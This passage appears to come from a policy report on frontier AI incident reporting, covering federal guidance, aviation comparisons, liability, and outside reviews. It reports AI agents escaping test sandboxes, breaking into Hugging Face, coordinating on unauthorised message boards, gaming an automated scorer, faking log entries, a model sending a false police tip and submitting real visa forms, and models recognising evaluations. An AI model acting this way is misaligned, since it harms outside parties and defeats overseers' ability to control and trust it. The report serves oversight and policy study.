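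The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. At the meeting, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, was given the job of building a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). New laws or rules were not discussed, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan.

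The system therefore did not exist when the Force told companies to report. Michael's department may also be an awkward recipient for reports, because it buys AI from some of these companies and had given Anthropic an ultimatum in February. A developer might reasonably worry that the department would bring up a frank report in the next contract negotiation.

### The October practices

The day after that meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published much more careful guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.) *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the sandboxes in which developers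 test models. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes its emphasis on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's agents escaped during this kind of testing.

The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must define the agent's task or maintain human oversight. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

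A near-miss is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them (prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent as instructed and do not regard its behaviour as the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies to a model with a planted backdoor. The exclusion separates two problems that need different fixes. A developer can respond to an attack by blocking the attacker's route, but if an agent crossed a limit unprompted, the cause may lie in its training.

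The agencies also distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. An AI system is the source of a control incident, while an information system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or operates a machine it was not permitted to use might cause a control incident without breaching any computer's security.

These definitions are far broader than California's, as a few events show.

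| Event | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May: an OpenAI agent tries to reach the internet through a package server and fails | Probably a near-miss | The network limit held, but later success was foreseeable |
| 26 May: OpenAI agents reach the internet | Control incident | They broke a limit that the operator had set |
| 11–13 July: the agents break into Hugging Face | Control incident and cybersecurity incident | They went beyond their task and compromised another company's servers |
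| An Anthropic model submits real visa applications | Probably a control incident | It left a practice environment; the State Department said its systems were not compromised |
| An invented case: a customer's agent leaks files after reading hidden instructions in an email | Cybersecurity incident only | An attacker directed the action |

If OpenAI had followed these practices in May, it would have had something to report to the government more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report anything, even after the break-in.

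Some cases are harder to classify. OpenAI's agents learned hacking methods from notes that other agents had left on an internal server. An agent that follows such a note is acting on a suggestion, but it would be unreasonable to treat a fellow agent as an outside attacker, and the definition refers to incidents involving "one or more" agents. The facts of the RubyGems case are still disputed, but if OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a flaw in the registry, the attempt could count as a near-miss because it failed, or as a control incident because the agents had already gone beyond their task.

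Anthropic's three intrusions resulted from a partner leaving a test environment connected to the internet. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that faulty test environments caused the recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that cybersecurity standards already several years old would have prevented them. Thallam may well be right about the cause, but human error would still not excuse a developer under the agencies' definition, because one of their examples of a control incident is an agent exploiting a misconfiguration introduced by human error.

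"Significant" is the least precise term in the definition. The agencies advise each developer to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they leave a common scale to future work. Until there is one, two companies could rate the same escape differently.

### From the incident to the report

The ten practices follow an incident through five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of staff and organisation |
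| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence; shutting down the activity |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting agents |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying the government; informing the public |

Several practices the agencies recommend would have addressed specific failures at OpenAI. Limiting communication between agents to intended channels would have ruled out the improvised message board. The agencies also advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. The recovery stage applies most directly, because OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet soon after the company restarted its test.

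In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) writes that the agencies expect a developer investigating an incident to preserve the evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. Tamper resistance matters because METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own logs. An investigator who relied on those logs could have reached a false conclusion even if no one at the company had lied.

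Root-cause analysis traces a failure back past its immediate trigger. At OpenAI, an agent reached the internet through a flaw in the package server. A deeper cause was that the server gave agents a shared place to store files. A still deeper cause was organisational, because the response to July's outage did not take account of what one team had seen in May. A report that covered only the flaw would lead to a software patch and leave the other two problems in place.

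The guidance provides channels for sharing information about incidents and near-misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. It also recommends that developers create channels through which a company that finds an unfamiliar agent on its servers can reach the developer responsible. Hugging Face, for example, spent several days without knowing whose agents had attacked it.

NIST is still working on the details. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin of 2 November, covers a May meeting with more than 400 participants. It lists future work on evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users.

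### Why a company might not report

Hoefer points out that a candid after-action report may set out exactly what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. These details help anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but they are just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor trying to establish fault.

The fear is realistic, since in 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on the bank's data breach. Decisions like that give a company's lawyers good reason to keep written findings short or to advise against writing them. Following the practices therefore means producing the documents that a developer's lawyers may least want.

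On 12 November, a month after threatening developers with consequences for late reporting, the Force changed its approach. An administration official told Eastland that the Force had advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. The Force reasoned that older standards for punishing companies after cyber incidents may be outdated and may discourage companies from sharing information.

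This was advice to agencies, given at a private meeting, and it did not change any law. Agencies can usually choose which cases to pursue, so they could follow the advice without asking Congress. But private plaintiffs could still sue, prosecutors could still bring charges, and states could still act on their own. California sued OpenAI over its models' cyberattacks that same month. Federal regulators may pose the least legal risk of these to a frontier developer, because no federal agency specifically regulates frontier training.

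The offer makes more sense for companies targeted by AI-powered attacks. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, says participants at the meeting also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report such attacks. A bank does have reason to fear federal regulators after a breach. Its report could also help the government, because a victim may notice an attack before the AI developer does.

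Companies have firmer protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields them from certain lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Congress had extended the act only to 11 December 2026, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries wanted it renewed through 2035. The act fits AI incidents only partly, because Congress wrote it for technical signs of an attack, such as malicious code or a newly found flaw. A log of the hacking methods an agent used might qualify, but an account of why staff let a test continue probably would not.

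### The comparison with aviation

Aviation has dealt with the same problem for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

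The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme the following year. NASA took over handling the reports in 1976 because pilots might hesitate to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of an unsafe event. NASA's analysts may call for details. They remove everything that identifies the reporter before adding the account to a public database. The system has collected more than two million reports.

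FAA rules forbid the agency from using the report itself in enforcement. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence as long as the violation was unintentional, the person reported it within ten days, and they had no violation in the previous five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents, which the Board investigates independently.

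Aviation uses confidential, protected reports for close calls and compulsory reports for disasters. The Force's approach was weaker in both respects because it demanded incident reports that no law required, and later offered leniency without publishing a list of conditions.

The analogy with aviation has limits. Removing names protects a reporter's identity when hundreds of thousands of people could have written the report, but there are so few frontier developers that a description of the model and the test would often be enough to identify the company. Pilots also have more reason to come forward. A promise of leniency matters most to someone who expects to be caught, and a controller or another crew may have seen a pilot's mistake, whereas a developer may be the only possible witness when its agent misbehaves on an internal server.

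The FAA's separate programme for companies is a closer model. An airline that discovers an unintentional violation normally avoids a civil penalty if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation and makes a lasting fix. A version for AI developers could set the same conditions, so that a company would lose leniency if it waited until journalists or researchers had found the incident.

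NIST might be the better counterpart to NASA. It has technical staff and cannot fine anyone, while Michael's department is a customer.

### GovAI's proposals and the case against immunity

According to Hoefer's summary, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that reporting rules cover near-misses and that governments find ways to encourage candid, early reports.

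The argument for reporting near-misses is strong. A single escape can look like a fluke, but twenty blocked attempts of the same kind show that a safeguard is under constant pressure and may eventually fail. Hoefer adds that a body of reports would show which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm, which could spare developers some unnecessary rules. However, agents that run millions of tasks may try to exceed their limits very often, so a government would need a severity scale, or summaries by type of event, to avoid being overwhelmed by trivial reports.

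Encouraging candour is harder, because the obvious reward is immunity, which has three possible drawbacks. It could deprive victims of compensation. If a developer's agents destroy a company's records, that company has a fair claim, and the developer's own report may be the best evidence for it. Immunity could also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents, if a developer could run a careless test and then escape liability by reporting the result. Finally, it may do little to increase candour. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed serious incidents without any promise of protection. OpenAI's first account left out the warnings of May and June, which were embarrassing as well as legally risky, and leniency from regulators would not have prevented the embarrassment.

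Much of this depends on whether the law protects the report or the conduct. Immunity for conduct spares a company punishment for what happened. Protection for the report only prevents opponents from using that document, so they must prove the same facts from logs, witnesses or other records. Protecting the report answers most of the objections, because a careless developer remains liable, and it should still make engineers more willing to write down what went wrong. The phrase reported from the November meeting, limits on "regulatory liability", sounds more like immunity for conduct.

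Congress has already passed a law that both requires companies to report incidents and protects those that do. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Regulators generally may not use a report to punish the company that filed it, and courts may not admit it as evidence. If a company fails to report, CISA can demand the information and then subpoena it, and may share what it obtains by subpoena with regulators and prosecutors.

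CIRCIA also shows how long a binding reporting duty can take to come into force. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported in July that the agency, which had missed the statutory deadline, expected to finish the necessary rule in about two months. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November. Once in force, the rule will mainly produce reports from victims of attacks, so a developer whose agent submits forms to the wrong website would probably not have to file one.

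### Proposals in Congress

Only Congress can create a lasting federal reporting duty designed for frontier developers, but several proposals before it have concentrated on testing. The Congressional Research Service mentions two. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which deals mainly with discrimination, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would set out frameworks for transparency and assessment, along with security testing of frontier models.

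The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. They would have to provide information on request, which could include training data and the model's weights. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill would give officials far better access than the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409, but they would still need to know enough about an incident during internal testing to request information about it.

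Thallam writes that Congress could plausibly create an incident-reporting regime. The October practices would give Congress a usable starting point, since the agencies have already separated control incidents from ordinary cyberattacks and defined a near-miss. Legislators would have to add a deadline, a severity threshold, a recipient for the reports and a penalty for failing to report. They would also have to decide what happens to the state laws. California, New York and Illinois already allow an equivalent federal standard to replace some of their requirements, so a weak federal law need not displace them unless Congress expressly overrides them.

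In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Unlike incident reports, these disclosures could reach officials before anything had gone wrong. If a model writes most of the code for its successor and also reviews that code, a mistake or hidden flaw could pass from one model to the next with few people in a position to notice.

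Such a disclosure would be useful only if it were specific, because a developer could truthfully state that it "uses AI throughout research" and tell the government almost nothing. Officials would learn more from a list of the models in internal use, the work each does without human review, and the changes since the previous report. The EU's Code of Practice already asks signatories for part of this in their Model Reports, but those are due around the time of release. A federal requirement could improve on that by asking for the information while the next model is still in training.

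## Outside reviews of what developers report

A government gets a complete incident report only if the developer's staff search the records of what the models did, notice the event, decide that it is serious enough to report, and describe it fully. Developers fell short at each of these steps in 2026. Outside reviewers have since checked some of the developers' accounts, but only by invitation and within limits the developers had agreed to.

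### Events that nobody had looked for

AI agents leave transcripts that record their actions and often their written reasoning. Large developers accumulate far more transcripts than their staff could read, so evidence of an incident can go unnoticed for months until somebody searches for it.

Anthropic found three break-ins among about 141,000 test runs and then widened its search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and published an account of four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet without permission. The fourth case dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

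All four tests came from the same outside partner, so the tests' network logs might have revealed the problem sooner. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the testing company Irregular had noticed unusual traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the logs, and whose job it was to review them. Casar had already asked about this on 10 August and complained that Anthropic's reply did not address it.

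OpenAI also went back over its records. Around the start of August, Calcalist, citing Reuters, reported that the company was investigating further containment failures and reviewing "broader activity from our models". One source described the failures as limited in scope. In September OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). Later that month, *Scoop* (Mills 2026, Axios) reported that leading AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

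The six cases OpenAI published are a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of episodes. The comparison is rough because the larger number covers more than one company and many of the episodes may be trivial, such as an agent trying a password that did not work. But officials cannot judge whether OpenAI picked the right cases without knowing what it left out and why.

Developers also have an incentive not to search thoroughly for incidents. A developer that does will have more to report than one that barely looks, and may seem more dangerous as a result. A government that receives no reports cannot tell whether there were no incidents or developers didn't look for them.

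### Events that took weeks to notice

Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026 are unusual because their dates are precise enough to measure the delays. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched "the description". It had been making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms.

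The other case involved visa applications. As Hoefer describes it, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. A State Department official told Axios that there was one application in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

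The public accounts give only the months of the visa applications and place their discovery in late September. In the ranges below, late September means the 21st to the 30th.

| | False police tip | Visa application in May | Visa applications in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | May | August |
| Anthropic found it | 28 September | Late September | Late September |
| Anthropic told the authority | 7 October | 8 October | 8 October |
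| From event to detection | 72 days | 113–152 days | 21–60 days |
| From detection to notice | 9 days | 8–17 days | 8–17 days |
| Total | 81 days | 130–160 days | 38–68 days |

For the police tip, nearly nine-tenths of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A 72-hour deadline counted from detection, like the one New York and Illinois are introducing, would have brought the notice forward by only six days, to 1 October. Better monitoring would therefore have shortened the delay much more than stricter reporting deadlines.

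The recipients did not catch the problem either. The police system marked the tip as spam and never passed it to homicide investigators, and the State Department processed none of the applications. Both outcomes were fortunate, but they meant that neither authority had a reason to investigate who had sent the forms. If Anthropic had not found the transcripts, these events would probably have stayed unknown.

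### Events judged too minor to report

A developer may know about an event but decide that the law does not require a report. The most serious documented example is the Hugging Face intrusion, which California officials agreed fell below SB 53's threshold. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover the takeover of the German website or the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models.

The police tip would not have qualified as a reportable incident under California's SB 53, because it injured nobody, caused no significant damage and did not involve a model deceiving its developer. The law might not apply to the model, since Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models and Haiku 4.5 may have used less training compute than the law's threshold of 10^26 operations.

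Staff often make the important judgement well before anyone consults a lawyer. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. After the intrusion, OpenAI said it would alert staff within 30 minutes when its systems detect a problem, and that unresolved problems would automatically pause the work. This gives tired or busy staff less opportunity to dismiss an alert without checking it, though someone must still decide when a problem is resolved.

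A decision not to report is especially hard for officials to check because it may leave no record. One remedy would be for developers to keep a register of each event they considered reporting but did not, with a brief reason, and an authority could inspect a sample of the entries. The register would miss events that nobody noticed, but it would show whether a company was interpreting its legal duties too narrowly.

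### Accounts that leave things out

OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face, in July, did not mention the warnings its staff had seen in May and June. Anthropic's public report of 9 October confirmed several incidents, including the one in Philadelphia, but Curi and colleagues noted that it did not go into detail about the other government agencies involved.

A company can have good reasons to omit information. An early account may leave out facts that the company has not yet established, and the name of an affected organisation may be confidential. Readers cannot distinguish these omissions from ones that protect the company's reputation, but an outside investigator can if they have access to the original records and are free to ask about what was left out.

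### The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the intrusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher had spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

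OpenAI set an 18-day period for the investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, from 7 to 13 July. Fortune's dates are close to what the investigation covered in practice, because almost all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later, and they had very little direct evidence from the first 11 days.

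The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and how they reasoned. They also agreed to exclude several subjects:

- the earlier incidents during training, which began in May
- the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- the extent of the security breach
- the quality of OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes
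- whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, and how training had produced it.

The limits on which subjects the investigators would assess matter more than the limits on dates. The alert of 27 June fell within the 18 days, but the investigators had agreed not to assess the decision to continue the test because it concerned OpenAI's safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's failures as an organisation. Those failures may be the most important part of the case for a regulator.

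OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators stated that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance is useful, and governments should expect one in any redacted review, but it doesn't cover questions the investigators had agreed not to examine.

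### What the investigators found

Despite these limits, the investigators' findings changed the public understanding of the attack. The agents on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some gave up their own chances of finishing a task to run experiments for the group, and one acted as a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments.

METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers to a test, as earlier accounts had said. Many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, a check that OpenAI had never built, as far as the investigators could tell.

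If the investigators' account is right, developers need to find and remove impossible tasks and stop agents from pooling their efforts to cheat, as well as keep the answers somewhere safer. Protecting the answers might have been enough if the agents had been trying only to get them.

The interviews also went beyond the agreed questions. Several OpenAI researchers said that the models involved had tended to create several kinds of unauthorised message board, not only the one used in July.

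On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps in this evidence, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then substantially revised and expanded their report. The original plan for a single two-day visit would have produced a considerably poorer account.

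The investigators estimated that agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. As far as they could see, all the faked entries were small experiments. They found no case in which an agent had successfully altered a transcript afterwards, but could not rule it out.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The first AI reviewer did not clearly say the description was deceptive, and a second partly excused it because other agents had approved the plan. The investigators saw no sign of lying but were not confident they would have noticed it.

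No independent party has publicly checked OpenAI's full account of the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. But METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the scope of their work.

### The price of an invitation

METR depends on good relationships with developers, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that this concern had affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

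Any reviewer who needs the developer's permission to return will feel this pressure. Paying the reviewer from public funds would not remove it if the developer could still refuse access. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* proposed requiring developers to accept an investigation once an incident passed a set level of severity. The investigators would have access and editorial independence like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

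METR wants later investigations to be more thorough. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes two of its proposals. Investigators could run automated searches over training data to see how often similar behaviour had occurred, and developers could retrain models without parts of that data to find out which parts had caused it. The searches could show whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, a question that OpenAI's terms excluded. Retraining would take longer and use much more compute, so it would make sense only for the most serious cases.

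In a reassessment published in September, Anthropic announced an initial agreement giving METR eight weeks to review Anthropic's incidents, and promised as much time as METR considers necessary. Eight weeks is a great improvement on six days, but any extension requires Anthropic's consent, so METR does not have the final say over when it has seen enough.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

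Outside reviewers can also examine a developer's general claims about safety, as METR has done several times for Anthropic. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after reading an unredacted copy. The review covered both the February version of the report and a revised one from 3 March. In May, METR (2026) took the same approach to a section on the risks of AI automating research. METR published two versions of each review, with an appendix describing how it did the review and how the two versions differed.

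Anthropic published its next risk report in August, describing the situation up to 15 July. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the 186-page report covers three dangers: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in the previous report.

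Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several lapses that Anthropic discussed in its report, including an occasion when unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Including these lapses suggests that Anthropic was not only trying to look good.

METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

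METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who had read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. Anthropic may have had sound security reasons for withholding the examples, but those reasons would not justify keeping them from a government that could protect them.

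The verdict of "low" risk is much less reassuring than it sounds. If the risk is low because the models cannot yet do enough damage, it must be reassessed for every more capable model. The review appeared 97 days after the date the risk report applied to, long enough for a developer to have begun using newer models. Officials can treat the review as informed evidence about Anthropic in July, but they should not rely on it for any models Anthropic was training in October.

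Voluntary reviews also cover only the companies that agree to take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside AI companies. SpaceXAI, the other developer among the top five that Epoch AI tracks, was not listed as a participant.

### When a model recognises a test

Much of the evidence in a risk report comes from the developer's own tests. Staff put a model in an invented situation, such as one where it could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and record what it does. The result is useful to officials only if the model would behave roughly the same way in a real situation.

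A model may recognise an artificial-looking scenario as a test and do what the testers want, because its training has included many tests and many descriptions of good behaviour. The developer then learns how the model acts when a scenario looks like a test, but much less about how it acts in real use. This can happen even if the developer does not intend to deceive anyone.

Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty in October 2025, in a passage about Claude Haiku 4.5 that Willison quotes. The company chose not to publish full results for scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model had often written that it thought it was being tested. Anthropic expected that in many other cases the model recognised the test without writing so. The same model later sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

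The problem had grown by the end of 2026. That December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence this could cost. Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no misbehaviour. The highest rate of misbehaviour, p, that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level comes from

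(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 tests, p, the highest rate of misbehaviour compatible with that result, is about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them and only the other 40 show its ordinary behaviour, p rises to about 7%, more than 20 times as high. The true rise may be smaller, because a model can suspect a test and still behave normally, or larger, because the other 40 tests may not resemble real work.

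Real incidents avoid part of this problem. In its reassessment, Anthropic found that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that often suspects a test can still fail to recognise when its actions have real effects. Officials may learn more about how a model behaves outside controlled tests from a full record of one such incident than from hundreds of clean test results.

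### The case for self-reporting

Developers still have a strong case for writing the first report themselves, because they know their systems best. METR spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers and needed their help to understand how the data had been assembled. Without that help, an inspector would have struggled to find the relevant transcripts.

Self-reporting is also faster than outside review. OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' role one day after connecting them with Hugging Face, and the METR and Redwood report came five weeks later. If a system is still under attack, other companies need a warning immediately, even if some of it turns out to be wrong.

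Transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models, so OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 direct excerpts from its models' reasoning. A detailed report can also help attackers if it describes a weakness that nobody has fixed.

The developers' best argument may be their own conduct. Anthropic searched millions of transcripts, though no law required it, then told the police, the State Department and the White House what it had found. OpenAI invited outsiders into an ongoing investigation. In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Anthropic pointed out that companies test models before release because they do not yet know what the models can do. Treating every failure in testing harshly could lead a company to test less, which is partly why some people favour legal protection for candid reports.

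These arguments support letting developers report first, but they do not rule out letting outsiders read the underlying records. METR's investigators read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts without publishing OpenAI's trade secrets. A company that discloses voluntarily may also stop when its leadership changes, when it comes under commercial pressure or when it has something worse to disclose.

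### The demand for verification

In November 2026 three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, made up of the leaders of the EU's member states. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the most demanding duties in the EU's rules depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify those claims, for example on compute use and evaluation results. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

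Compute claims are the easier of the two to check. A developer that declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, would have needed about 5.6 million hours on H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. If its records showed 9 million hours for the same model, the AI Office could ask what the other 3.4 million were for, and the developer would have to answer. Those hours might have an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments that the rules exclude.

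Evaluation results are harder to check. The AI Office could repeat a developer's tests and get the same numbers, which would rule out invented results. But if the model recognised the tests the first time, it would probably recognise them again. Officials would need scenarios the developer had not seen, or records of how the model had behaved in real work.

Verifying incident reports would take the most effort. The METR and Redwood investigation needed three experts, six days on site and about $400,000 of computing, mostly to examine one week of one incident. The AI Office could not do that for every report. It could investigate the most serious incidents and a few others chosen at random, as tax authorities do when they audit returns. Developers would then know that officials might read the logs behind any report.

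## Evidence that does not come from the developer

A developer that stays silent about a training run, or gives false figures for it, still needs buildings, electricity, chips and staff, and officials can look for evidence in all of these. If a model harms someone outside the company, the victim may also come forward. Physical evidence is useful for establishing how much computing power a developer has and where it is, but to find out what a model did inside the company, a government usually needs records or a witness.

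### From megawatts to a training run

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how outsiders can estimate a data centre's computing power without its owner's help. Epoch first looks for the site in satellite images, where large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Local air-quality permits often list the number and capacity of the generators, because diesel engines pollute.

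Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center's cooling equipment is a good guide to the power used inside. Epoch multiplies the number of cooling units by the capacity of each, then allows for heat from other sources such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, and a permit listed almost exactly the same figure.

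At Stargate Abilene in Texas, OpenAI uses chips that the cloud company Oracle owns. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the power of the computing equipment there at 824 MW, or 103 MW for each of eight buildings. Three steps lead from that figure to the length of a training run:

1. Nvidia's B200 chip draws up to 1,200 watts, and the equipment around it raises this 1.74-fold, to about 2,088 watts. If every chip on the site is a B200, there are 824,000,000 ÷ 2,088, or about 395,000 of them.
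2. Each B200 has a peak speed of about 5 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, which Epoch believes most frontier training runs use. Together they reach about 1.97 × 10^21. Epoch thinks the site also has some newer B300s and gives 2.02 × 10^21, equivalent to about 1.02 million H100s.
3. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 ÷ (2.02 × 10^21), or 49,500 seconds, which is about 14 hours.

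The whole site needs about 2.8 days if each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the more realistic speed used for the 29-day run in the first section.

Epoch's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Abilene, that would mean anything from about 590 to 1,150 MW, and a run of two to four days. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because Oracle told investors in September that six of the eight buildings had 618 MW. But Epoch inferred from the pace of construction that the last two were operating by 1 November, and it has misjudged dates before. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch once thought the site had reached 600 MW of total power on 1 April 2026, but moved the date to late May after a post by Oracle implied about half that. Epoch also cut its estimate for Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 million to 1.0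 million H100-equivalents after an industry expert explained that some of the buildings were not for AI.

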